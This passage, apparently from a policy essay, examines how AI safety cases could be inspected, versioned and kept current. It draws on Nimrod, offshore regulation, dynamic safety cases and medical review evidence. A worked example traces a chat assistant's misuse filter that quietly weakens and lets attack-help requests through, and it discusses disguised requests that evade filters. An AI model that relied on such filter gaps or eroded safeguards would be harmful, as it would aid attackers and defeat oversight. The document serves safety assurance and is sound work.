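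In the same speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But he complained that military safety cases had become long, obscure documents that consultants wrote to satisfy the rules and everyone else left on a shelf. Auditors usually checked the process and not the substance. He recommended one concise "risk case" for each type of aircraft, written in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain it, and kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life. He chose the new name to stop writers from assuming at the outset that the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the risk case approach and rejected it.

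### Would a public history have exposed the fault?

A version history would have made the treatment of H73 look suspicious. The risk of a catastrophic fire was listed as open and unclassified in one version and as tolerable in a later one. A reader with no engineering training could have asked what the ministry had learned in between, and the ministry would have had no good answer. Counting the open hazards in each version would also have shown how much work remained when BAE handed over its reports.

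But the ministry's team and QinetiQ already had the reports. The review criticizes both for not reading them properly, which suggests that a proper reading would have revealed the problem. A public history could have added more readers. However, the ministry was very unlikely to publish a list of unresolved fire hazards on an aircraft that was flying over a war zone, and few members of the public could have judged the engineering. The most useful extra readers would have been the ground crews, who knew the aircraft well, and the ministry could have shown them every version without publishing anything.

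So an expert reading a public history would probably have noticed the unexplained rating, but the ministry was very unlikely to publish one. The case is at least as awkward for supporters of confidential inspection, because QinetiQ had the access they want inspectors to have and didn't use it.

Defenders of confidential inspection can fairly reply that QinetiQ was an adviser, not a regulator. The ministry owned the aircraft and also judged whether it was safe, while its support organization was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. HSE, by contrast, does not operate oil platforms. Haddon-Cave's review called for an independent military airworthiness authority, which suggests he thought closed supervision could work if the supervisor was separate from the operator. Nimrod is therefore stronger evidence against hired advisers and self-regulation than against inspectors like HSE's.

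### Inspection of AI developers so far

On November 18, 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report listing ten gaps in British AI regulation. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee warns that this arrangement doesn't guarantee access to models before release, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. Its list of what is missing includes independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt deployment. If the government filled these gaps, an AI regulator would have roughly the powers that HSE has offshore.

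For now these are only recommendations. Even a law might have limited reach, because the committee notes that most of the leading models are developed outside British jurisdiction, by American and Chinese companies. Britain could still set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but inspecting a laboratory in California would be harder.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors under the White House's AI accord of September 2026. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

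| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

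The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The list also includes no power to refuse a release and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. An offshore operator has a verifier that it works with and a regulator that can shut it down. The accord's auditors resemble the verifier, but nothing in the list resembles the regulator. Their position is therefore uncomfortably close to QinetiQ's, although a conscientious auditor could do much better than QinetiQ did.

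RAND, a research organization, examined how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators get companies to follow security rules, and identified four essentials: capable institutions, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. The accord begins to address verification, but each company uses its own internal standards. The only apparent enforcement is embarrassment, which works better if auditors publish their findings.

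The value of the audits also depends on how the auditors work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmation from robustness assessments. In confirmation, an outsider checks how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses different methods. For the chat assistant, confirmation would check whether the company had scored its 40 practice break-ins correctly, while a robustness assessment might use new break-ins the company had never seen. Confirmation alone could catch a scoring error but would probably miss a badly chosen set of break-ins.

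Even an excellent AI inspector would have less settled science to rely on than an offshore inspector. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. An AI inspector would often have to use their own judgment to refuse a safety case from a company that knows its model better, and some inspectors would avoid that conflict. Outsiders would also struggle to interpret an acceptance without seeing the reasons for it.

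### A private file with a public register

Supporters of publication have two replies. The first is that a closed regulator can come to share the industry's assumptions or run short of staff without anyone outside noticing. Nimrod supports this, at least for supervisors who are not independent. The second is that confidential inspection can be combined with a public record. A developer can keep the full text private, as Anthropic does with its risk reports, while somebody publishes a register of the versions.

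Suppose the company in the example learns in September of a way to disguise harmful requests so that they get past its filter. It installs a new filter and writes version 4 of its safety case. The two records might look like this.

| | Inspector's file | Public register |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Published September 21; coverage date September 14 | The same |
| Deployed system | Model 2, filter 2, with all settings | Model 2, filter 2 |
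| Change | Full redline, including the disguise | Sub-claim B revised; two passages redacted because they describe an attack |
| Reason | Testers' logs and the company's analysis | Changed safeguard, after new evidence |
| Test result | Transcripts of 200 attempts | 3 of 200 attempts beat the filter |
| Inspector's decision | Full assessment | Accepted September 18; inspector repeated 50 attempts and read the other transcripts |

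The register shows readers when the argument changed, what kind of change it was and which version the inspector accepted, without revealing how to beat the filter. This answers most of the argument for secrecy. An entry that would alert attackers to an unfixed vulnerability could wait until the company had fixed it, as long as the register later showed both dates.

The register doesn't let readers check the inspector's work. If the real reason for the new filter was a cheaper supplier, only someone with the private file could find out. Readers would also have to trust that the two redacted passages describe an attack and not an embarrassing test result. A second inspector could audit a sample of redactions, but readers would then have to trust that inspector. Confidential inspection keeps its advantage on the details that determine whether a system is safe.

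Companies would probably be just as frank in private if there were also a public register. The engineer's admission about the hurried test would stay in the private file, because the public entry needs only facts that are hard to phrase defensively, such as dates and test results. A company that feared leaks or a future disclosure order might still be guarded in private, but it would have the same fear without a register.

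The register is a weaker answer to the charge of false scrutiny, and could even make the problem worse, because "accepted" from an official inspector carries more weight than "approved" from a reviewer the company suggested. The last row of the table is meant to limit the damage by making inspectors state what they did. Under a similar rule, QinetiQ would have had to write that it had read none of BAE's reports, or lie about it on the record. Over several years, the register would also help people notice a captured or overworked regulator, such as one that had accepted all 60 revisions it received within two days each and repeated no tests.

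The replies are therefore good arguments against keeping the history secret, but not against inspection. Inspectors should have the full file and the power to reject it, and the public should have the register. Where inspectors lack that power, as under the accord, publication matters more, because outside pressure is then a developer's main reason to fix problems.

Neither record shows a change until the company declares it. Offshore, the operator also makes the first decision about what is material, but an oil platform is hard to move unnoticed, whereas an AI company can turn off a filter by changing a setting. An inspector who waited for the next marked-up document would not have found that Anthropic's contractors were working without bioweapon filters, but testing the live service might have revealed it.

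## The case for a record that follows the running model

A journal article reports finished work. Marongiu and colleagues ran their HIV tests before they published, so later changes to their laboratory could not affect what they had measured. A safety case, by contrast, makes a continuing claim about a system that its developer keeps adjusting.

Supporters of the third position conclude that a history of documents records the wrong thing. Suppose the company in the example weakens its filter in October and next revises its safety case in March. A complete set of versions, with signed reviews, would show an argument that went unchanged for five months, although it was false throughout. Supporters therefore want changes in the running system to trigger changes in the argument, and the record to show both.

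A safety argument can fail even if neither it nor the system changes. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety argument assumes that drivers act on the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption fails. Kelly and McDermid think nearly every safety case will need updating, because its first version rests on predictions about a system that has not yet operated.

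Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* against mistaking a safety case for the written report, since a safety case is also a way of thinking about and managing safety. If they are right, a file of reports can at best show that work at particular points in time.

### From a claim to a decision

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli introduced "dynamic safety cases" to let engineers manage safety proactively throughout a system's life. Their paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, used an example from aviation, and its new step was connecting safety monitoring to changes in the argument. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, their "Checkable Safety Arguments" would tie claims to live measurements, and a management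 system would partly automate the revisions.

The measurements are called safety indicators. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) builds each one from a metric, a threshold and an exposure, for example "no more than 2 failures in 10 operations". UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to attach indicators to the claims in their safety cases. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but can also be false when the indicator does not. UL 4600 requires developers to supplement "lagging" indicators, such as accident counts, with "leading" ones, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, which can give warning before anyone is hurt.

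Denney and Pai work through an invented case in which an aircraft steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centerline. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%, from which Denney and Pai derive a threshold of 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. The operator then lets aircraft stray farther before the safeguard disengages the network, hoping to get more of them through. The safeguard now fails 4 times in 10 by the original requirement. Adding these results to the flight tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%.

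That looks like a small decline. Denney and Pai feed it into a model of the whole chain of events, along with a higher estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings. The probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The official risk level is still "low", so a history of ratings would not show the change, but the ratio of new risk to old is 1.49. When the operator relaxes the emergency braking as well, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is about 15 times the original figure and exceeds the approved limit, perhaps without a single accident. Denney and Pai call it "practical drift" when people loosen safeguards to improve performance and take the lack of accidents as a sign that nothing is wrong. AI companies seem at least as exposed to it as airports, because they are always under pressure to make their products faster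 and less prone to refuse requests.

A safety case can include triggers for revision that apply before anything fails. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training, measured as a share of the original training compute. Once the developer uses up these allowances, it must prepare a new safety case. This trigger works like an expiration date, which is useful for claims that nobody can measure every week.

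After a trigger, someone has to decide what to do. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, suggest that if the risk has risen but is still under the limit, the operator can improve the weak safeguard or accept the risk. If the risk is over the limit, the operator should stop operating the system and reassess the design. Ratiu and colleagues list some steps for vehicles that fall short of grounding the fleet, such as lower speeds or a smaller operating area. An AI company could similarly disable one feature, or limit it to verified customers, before withdrawing a model.

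### Tracing a failure through an argument

When an indicator shows that a claim has failed, the company needs to find out which other claims depended on it. Kelly and McDermid complain that ordinary text obscures these dependencies. They draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which arrows link each claim to its evidence, supporting claims and assumptions. Faulty evidence casts doubt on the claim it supports, then on the claim above that, and so on to the top. A changed assumption can cast doubt on more claims, because an assumption attached to one claim also applies to every claim beneath it.

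These rules identify everything that a change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. In Kelly and McDermid's main example, the control system of a nuclear reactor must respond in less than 5 seconds. The slowest response was 2.7 seconds according to an analysis of the code, and 2.4 seconds in tests. Later somebody discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. The analysis no longer counts, but the test result still supports the claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers can accept a weaker argument, save the repair for a later batch of changes, or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they have to update that figure, but the claim that the system responds in less than 5 seconds still holds.

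When a system changes, software can help identify which parts of its safety case need attention. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a method that takes the old system, the new one and a map from the system to its safety case, then marks each part of the safety case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse".

Kelly and McDermid also advise engineers to record where they decided that a change had no impact, and why. These records would be valuable to an auditor, because a company can evade scrutiny most easily by deciding that a claim is unaffected and saying nothing.

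### A filter that begins to fail

The company with the chat assistant has now published version 4 of its safety case, covering model 2 and filter 2. Sub-claim B, about the filter, rests on three smaller claims:

- B1: the filter blocks at least 97% of requests for help with simple attacks.
- B2: the company suspends an account after five blocked requests, so an attacker has less than a 20% chance of getting an answer first.
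- B3: the filter runs on every product that contains the model.

Each Monday the company sends 500 harmful test requests through its live products. A filter that only just met the 97% standard would let about 15 through on average. The company sets its trigger at 23, which such a filter would reach by chance about 3% of the time. Seven requests get through on October 5. On October 12, 40 get through, so the filter is blocking only 92% of the test requests.

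The engineers discover that on Friday, October 9, a colleague reduced how much of the conversation the filter reads, to make the assistant respond faster. Nobody had thought of this as a safety change. The engineers trace the failure through the argument.

| Claim | Mark | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| B1: filter blocks at least 97% | Revise | False: it blocked 92% |
| B2: less than a 20% chance before suspension | Revise | False: the chance was about 34% |
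| B3: filter runs on every product | Recheck | No impact: every product blocked about 92%, so the filter was running on all of them |
| A: assistant cannot guide an attack on a well-defended network | Reuse | No impact: the company had tested the model with the filter off |
| Top claim: added risk is low | Recheck | Unsupported until the company repairs the filter |

B2 is easy to miss because its text doesn't include the 97% figure. An attacker gets an answer before suspension unless the filter blocks all of the first five attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance of an answer is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, when the filter meets its 97% standard. When the filter blocks 92%, the chance is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%, so a five-point drop in the block rate more than doubles the risk in B2.

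The company restores the old setting on October 13. If the repair had taken weeks, it would have had to withdraw sub-claim B and turn off the assistant's help with computer security. The company publishes the following entry after the repair, when publishing it can no longer help attackers.

| Field | Version 5 |
|---|---|
| Published | October 19 |
| Coverage date | October 14 |
| Deployed system | Model 2, filter 2; filter read shorter passages October 9–13 |
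| Trigger | October 12: 40 of 500 test requests got through (trigger: 23) |
| Reason | Changed safeguard |
| Unsupported October 9–13 | B1, B2, sub-claim B, top claim |
| Checked, no impact | A, B3, with reasons |
| Repair | Old setting restored; 8 of 500 got through on October 14 |
| Change to the argument | Staff must now test any change to what the filter reads before it goes live |
| Reviewer's verdict | None yet; next review November 16 |

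The rating is "low" in both version 4 and version 5, and a redline would show little more than one new sentence about testing. The most useful line in the entry gives the dates when the top claim was unsupported. From those dates, a business customer that noticed something odd on October 11 would know to look again, which it could not have learned from either version of the text.

The company knows the date the filter began to fail only because it logged the change of setting. If attackers had found a new trick instead, the company could have said only that the failure probably began between the two Monday tests.

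### Comparing texts and comparing arguments

Suppose the company makes two edits in its next version. It renames the assistant, which changes 300 lines, and it adds one word to B3, which now reads "the filter runs on every consumer product that contains the model".

In a line-by-line comparison, the new name appears throughout and the added word looks like a helpful detail. The new name doesn't affect the argument, but the added word removes a premise that the conclusion needs. The old B3 covered a bank's customer-service bot built on the model, and the new one doesn't. The top claim still covers every kind of public access, but the argument now gives no reason to think that anyone is filtering the bank's bot.

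Software engineers have developed a way to find such changes. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (2014) compares what two versions of a model allow rather than how they are written, and illustrates each difference with a "diff witness", an example that fits only one version. When the method compares two versions of a company's hiring procedure, it returns a single example, in which the new employee is external. An engineer can see at once that the rules for external employees have changed and the rules for internal ones have not. For the edited B3, the witness would be the bank's bot running without a filter, which a customer could understand without reading either version.

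The method was designed for diagrams of software, in which every symbol has an exact meaning, but a safety case for a chat assistant consists mostly of English sentences. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) avoids this problem by building exact meanings into its templates. That would be hard to do for a claim about what an untrained attacker can do. A simpler tool could still list each claim whose wording or support had changed, along with every claim that depends on it. The list would have one entry for B3 and none for the new name. A reader would still have to notice the word "consumer", but would only have to check a few claims instead of 300 lines.

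Such a tool depends on the company's own diagram. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that their method is only as good as the match between the diagram and the full document, and that the diagram omits some dependencies, such as those between two pieces of evidence. A company could also leave an awkward assumption out of the diagram and mention it only in the full document. Outsiders therefore need the redline as well, to check whether the diagram is complete.

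### What the indicators would miss

Indicators cover only what somebody can count, and a company could hardly attach one to the assumption that two kinds of attack make up the whole risk. An indicator may also measure the wrong thing. The company's Monday test uses requests that its own staff wrote, so if attackers find a new way to disguise harmful requests, the filter could fail constantly in real use and still block 98% of the test requests.

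Ratiu and colleagues raise eleven such challenges to their own argument for indicators. They respond with "meta-indicators", which monitor whether the indicators work. One counts how often a high-level indicator crosses its threshold while none of the indicators below it do. If police traced an attack to the assistant in a month when every Monday test looked fine, the company would know its tests had a gap.

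This is a good way to learn from frequent, minor failures. It helps much less with catastrophes, because the first catastrophe to expose a gap may be the one the safety case was supposed to prevent. Denney and Pai concede that concerns about quantifying rare events are legitimate, and regard the risk ratio as only a step toward an answer. For the worst risks, live indicators can show that a known safeguard has weakened, but not that there were enough safeguards to begin with.

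A company can also tamper with its indicators by moving the threshold. UL 4600 calls for developers to consider updating their indicators when they assess a software update, and to link each measurement to the configuration it came from. A public record should require a separate entry and a reason for each new threshold, as it does for each new limit.

### Too many updates, and no stable text

Too many entries in a record can hide important changes as well as too few can. If the company had 50 indicators like its Monday test, all at their limits, chance would produce about 78 false alarms a year. Tracing multiplies the work because careful methods flag too much. Kelly and McDermid call their rules "pessimistic", and *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* notes that a later method also produces false positives.

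Denney and colleagues reduce the number of updates by separating what happens during an aircraft's missions from what happens between them, and by changing a risk estimate only when an event is more frequent than the argument assumed. That rule may be suitable for adjusting an estimate, but it would work poorly as an alarm. The company would have to investigate whenever more than 15 requests got through, which would happen in over 40% of weeks with a filter that just met its standard. A threshold that allows for chance variation is better. A company should publish a new version only when the status of a claim changes, and routine readings can go in a log. Ratiu and colleagues also propose a meta-indicator for overload, which detects when new alarms arrive before staff have finished analyzing the old ones.

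The reviewers' objection is harder to answer. In the company's earlier record, the reviewer took three to five weeks to judge each version. If software rewrote the argument every Monday, it would replace each version before the reviewer had finished judging it.

Automatic updates can also apply rules that reviewers should question. Denney and colleagues color each claim green, orange or red according to the claims beneath it, and offer two rules for red. Under the strict rule, one red claim turns the claim above it red. Under the permissive rule, a green claim beside it prevents this. In the October failure, B1 and B2 would be red and B3 green, so the permissive rule would keep sub-claim B from turning red, although B needs all three. A reviewer who saw only the colors might not know which rule the company had chosen.

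The most promising reply is to fix review points in advance. The company would freeze the text on announced dates, say every three months, and reviewers would judge the frozen version along with a list of everything that had happened since the last one. Kelly and McDermid similarly suggest batching repairs. Anthropic's risk reports already come close to being such review points, since they have coverage dates and a regular schedule.

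Batching revisions could let a company leave a false claim standing until the next review date. The company can avoid this by updating a claim's status separately from its wording. When the Monday test fails, it marks B1 "unsupported" the same day, at least in the private record, and can take until the next review point to rewrite the argument. Reviewers then get a stable text, and inspectors and customers can find out that a safeguard has failed without waiting for the rewrite. Offshore operators likewise submit material changes without waiting for their next full review.

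### What exists in 2026

Tools for parts of this have existed for years. Kelly and McDermid's Safety Argument Manager let engineers trace the damage from a change through a diagram and repair it. *Assurance Case Maintenance* describes fortiss's tool ExplicitCase, which offers similar help. Indicators are probably the best-established part, because UL 4600 requires them.

Denney and Pai's prototype, in a NASA tool called AdvoCATE, connects more of the steps. It takes in live data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators, and shows beside each linked claim whether its threshold has been met. But it carries only single best estimates through the risk model, without their uncertainty. Denney and Pai also leave for future work how to determine which changes to make to the system and the safety case.

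Complete systems in regular use are hard to find, even for machines much simpler than a frontier model. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues wrote in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (December 2025) that practical applications "remain scarce", and chose robots that work alongside people as a test case. Researchers are also still working on the basic methods. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a new way to adjust confidence in an argument while the system runs.

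For frontier AI, nearly all of this is still a proposal. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for cyber risks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds a pattern for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", in which the developer compares the new version with the old and keeps timestamped evidence for both. It also sketches a registry where oversight bodies could trace changes between approved versions. Its case study, however, applies a different pattern to an AI tool that helps a government score bids for contracts.

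The developers' own commitments are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework's commitment that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. The company in the example answers that question with the number 23. A developer that already tests its safeguards in service could do the same for its most important claims without waiting for better software, since a spreadsheet could hold the October entry.

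## Whether published review histories work in medicine

Some medical journals have published their reviews for more than two decades, so medicine is the best place to look for evidence that the practice works. Publishing reviews might lead reviewers to write better reports, authors to correct their claims, and outsiders to use the record to find faults that everyone else had missed. The studies suggest that publication does little harm to the quality of reviewers' reports and may improve it slightly. Authors fix many of the problems that reviewers raise but leave a large share unfixed. Outsiders have found thousands of altered claims but have had much less success in getting anyone to correct them.

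### What reviewers write when others can see it

A journal can have its reviewers sign their reports, publish the reports, or do both, as F1000Research does. *The present and future of peer review* treats signing and publishing as distinct practices, and they seem to have different effects. The BMJ tested them separately.

Open review in medicine began with naming reviewers to authors. In early 1998, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues tested this on 125 papers, as reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999). They invited two reviewers for each paper and chose at random which one to ask to be named. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer had agreed to be named, scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven points, such as whether the reviewer was constructive and backed up the criticisms. The researchers considered 0.4 points the smallest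 difference in score that would matter to an editor.

The second trial, reported in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), was about publication. Between November 1999 and July 2000, the researchers randomly divided 558 papers into two groups. BMJ reviewers already signed the reports that authors received. In one group, the researchers told reviewers who had agreed to review a paper that their signed report might also appear on the journal's website.

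| | Naming reviewers to authors | Posting signed reports online |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the main analysis | 113 | 471 |
| Average quality, more open group | 3.09 | 3.40 |
| Average quality, comparison group | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Invited reviewers who declined | 35%, against 23% | 54%, against 55% |
| Average time spent on a review | Similar | 182 minutes, against 157 |

Neither change noticeably affected quality, and in both trials the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.4. Reviewers were not significantly more likely to recommend publication either.

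The refusal rates are easier to misread. The gap in the naming trial was only just statistically significant, and nine of the 44 people who declined to be named gave opposition in principle as their main reason. In the posting trial, more than half of the 1,039 people invited said no or never replied. They did so before learning which group they were in, which is why the two groups' rates match. Everyone was invited knowing that their review might be published, so the researchers could not tell how many people that prospect put off. Van Rooyen and colleagues report that, of the first-choice reviewers who declined, 44% were too busy and 28% did not reply.

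A larger problem with applying these results to safety cases is that the editors' scores do not measure accuracy. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that a review can score well and still be wrong. They mention an earlier experiment that tested accuracy more directly, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. The reviewers whose names the authors would see were no better at detecting its errors than the other reviewers.

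*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomized trials of naming reviewers. It left out the BMJ's posting trial because reviewers in both groups had signed their reports. Naming reviewers improved their reports by 0.14 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the BMJ's scale. It also seemed to make reviewers more lenient, lowering their odds of recommending rejection by 44%. At that rate, if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of a set of papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%. Results varied a good deal between trials, so the size of this effect is uncertain. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* says that in a trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry, signed reports scored 5.5% higher, and 245 of 322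 reviewers agreed to sign.

Bruce and colleagues found a bigger benefit from adding a statistician to the reviewers, which improved the quality of the final article by 0.58 standard deviations. This result is from only 105 manuscripts at one Spanish journal, and it is for the quality of the article, not the review. Still, it suggests that who reviews a safety case may matter more than whether anyone publishes the review.

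Publishing reports without names looks safer than naming reviewers. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied five Elsevier journals that published reviewers' reports and let reviewers choose whether to add their names. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9% after the experiment began, but it had probably been falling already, and it also fell at similar journals that were not publishing reports. After adjusting for the trend, the study found no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or speed. Only 8.1% of reviewers let the journals print their names, and those who did had usually written more favorable reviews.

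More recently, *Comparison of Content in Published and Unpublished Peer Review Reports* (Álvarez-García, Garcia-Costa and colleagues) compared about 158,000 reports from 233 medical journals. Published reports typically had 22 sentences, compared with 17 for unpublished ones, and the difference was largest in sentences that offered suggestions or solutions. The study was observational and the researchers could not see the manuscripts, so the difference may arise because journals that publish reports attract different papers or reviewers.

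Named reviewers of an AI safety case may go easy on the developer because they hope to work there one day. Anonymous reports would avoid this problem, but they would also hide reviewers' conflicts of interest from readers. An evaluator such as METR can sign as an organization, so that readers know who is responsible and its staff have some protection. For individual reviewers, the office that runs the process could publish their conflicts of interest without their names.

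### What authors do with the reviews

Wellcome, a large funder of medical research, opened its own platform in November 2016 and hired F1000 to run it. The platform had 160 articles and 460 reviews after its first 14 months, according to figures published by Kiley, then Wellcome's head of open research.

| Verdict | Reports on version 1 | Reports on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 244 (63%) | 69 (92%) |
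| Approved with Reservations | 132 (34%) | 5 (7%) |
| Not Approved | 9 (2%) | 1 (1%) |

The 92% approval rate in the right-hand column covers only articles whose authors revised them and whose reviewers came back, so we can't conclude that revision raised the rate from 63%. Kiley does not say how many articles authors revised or how many stalled, and some of the 160 were only a few weeks old. Lawrence and Tracz, who worked at F1000, write that a "significant proportion" of authors on its platforms revise their articles, but give no figure.

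More recent and more detailed figures come from eLife, a biology and medicine journal. Like the F1000 platforms, it publishes an article with its reviews and then lets the authors decide whether to revise. Its editors and reviewers rate the strength of the evidence on a scale from "inadequate" to "exceptional", and rate it again after a revision. The authors choose when to declare a version final.

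Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, compared the first and last ratings of 2,051 articles that had a final version. The rating went up for 43.8% of them, stayed the same for 53.7% and went down for 2.4%. The weakest articles improved most often. Of the 475 first rated "incomplete", 77% improved, as did 33 of the 41 first rated "inadequate". Authors declared only 3.6% of the articles final without revising them, and none of those had first been rated "inadequate".

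These numbers are encouraging, but they come from eLife's own staff, and the people who rated the revisions had often asked for them. They also leave out articles without a final version. Of the 2,918 articles eLife had published in this way by the end of 2024, 516 had no final version a year later. Some authors may have revised their article without declaring it final, while others had probably run out of interest or money. If none of the 516 improved, the share with a better rating would fall from 44% to about 35%. For a safety case, an abandoned revision is the most worrying outcome, because the model may stay in service while the argument for it remains "incomplete".

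A better rating also doesn't show whether the authors ran another experiment or only toned down their claims. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers to Comment on Reporting Items*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues instead followed individual criticisms from the reviews of 533 manuscripts to the published articles. The manuscripts came from two earlier trials that had reminded some reviewers to check for ten pieces of information that authors often leave out. Reviewers who received the reminder questioned 21.1% of the items, compared with 13.1% for those who did not. But some of the extra questions concerned manuscripts that the journals rejected, and authors ignored others. By the time the articles appeared, the difference had shrunk from 8 percentage points to 2.6. In all, authors adequately reported only 278 of the 505 items that reviewers had criticized (55%).

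These authors had editors who could have insisted on the changes. A developer would have no such editor, so expecting more than 55% would be optimistic. The chat assistant's record has one reply for each version, so its developer could easily answer two simple objections and quietly drop a hard one. Giving every objection its own line, which stays open until the reviewer accepts the change or the developer refuses it and explains why, would be better. Readers could then count the open objections without reading the reviews.

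### How trial registries preserve a claim

Clinical trial registries are a closer precedent for catching a changed claim than reviews of journal articles, which show how authors respond to critics. Before a trial starts, the researchers enter its details in a public registry. These include the primary outcome, which is the main result they intend to measure, such as the average change in pain on a 100-point questionnaire after 12 weeks.

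Trial registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the outcome after seeing the data. Suppose they test a useless drug and measure 20 different things. If the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, the probability that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who report only that one can make the drug look effective. The registry entry lets readers see that they had planned to measure something else.

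Researchers can edit their entries later, for good or bad reasons. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, does well on several of the seven questions for judging a revision. It keeps a dated copy of every version of an entry, readers can compare any two versions to see what changed, and someone other than the researchers holds the record. It does much less to explain why an outcome changed, and it has no reviewer reports.

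Researchers changed the primary outcome after the trial started in 40.7% of 27,227 drug trials that began between 2008 and 2022, according to *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model* by Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues. They used a language model to compare each trial's registry entry at the start of the trial with its latest one. The figure was 47.7% for trials with industry funding and 32.9% for the rest, and changes became less common over the years.

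Those percentages are approximate. The language model was good at detecting added or removed outcomes but less reliable at judging whether an edited outcome had changed substantially, and edits were the most common kind of change. Many of the changes were presumably innocent, since a better questionnaire can come out or patients can be hard to recruit. The history shows which trials to question, but someone still has to ask why their outcomes changed.

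Until recently, researchers had to compare entries by hand, which limited such studies to a few hundred trials. Ying, Vorland and colleagues, in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, tested an automated method on 150 trials. It took about two minutes per trial, matched old outcomes with new ones almost perfectly, and identified specific changes correctly 87% to 95% of the time. People then needed 27 minutes per trial to check its answers. At that rate, one person would need about six years to check every trial in Bulovic and colleagues' study. Both teams used models that are now well out of date, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

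### What happened when outsiders complained

A registry history shows only that an entry changed. Someone still has to compare the article with the entry to learn whether the article is misleading. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over several weeks. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. If a trial's researchers had dropped or added outcomes without declaring it, the team sent the journal a correction letter and checked whether the journal printed it.

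The team checked 67 trials and found that 58 needed a correction letter. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the trial reports left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 unplanned ones without disclosing the change, or about five of each per trial. All the journals had endorsed a reporting standard meant to prevent this.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some published every letter they received and others published none. Goldacre and colleagues found that editors often misunderstood the standard their own journals had endorsed. In a companion paper on the trial researchers' replies, Goldacre and colleagues found that some researchers also failed to recognize that they needed to declare changes in the article itself.

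COMPare is probably the best evidence that outsiders can use dated records to find faults. The team did not need inside information or the journals' permission, and in most cases anyone could have repeated the comparison. But the team could not correct the articles itself. That was up to the editors, who had already approved them.

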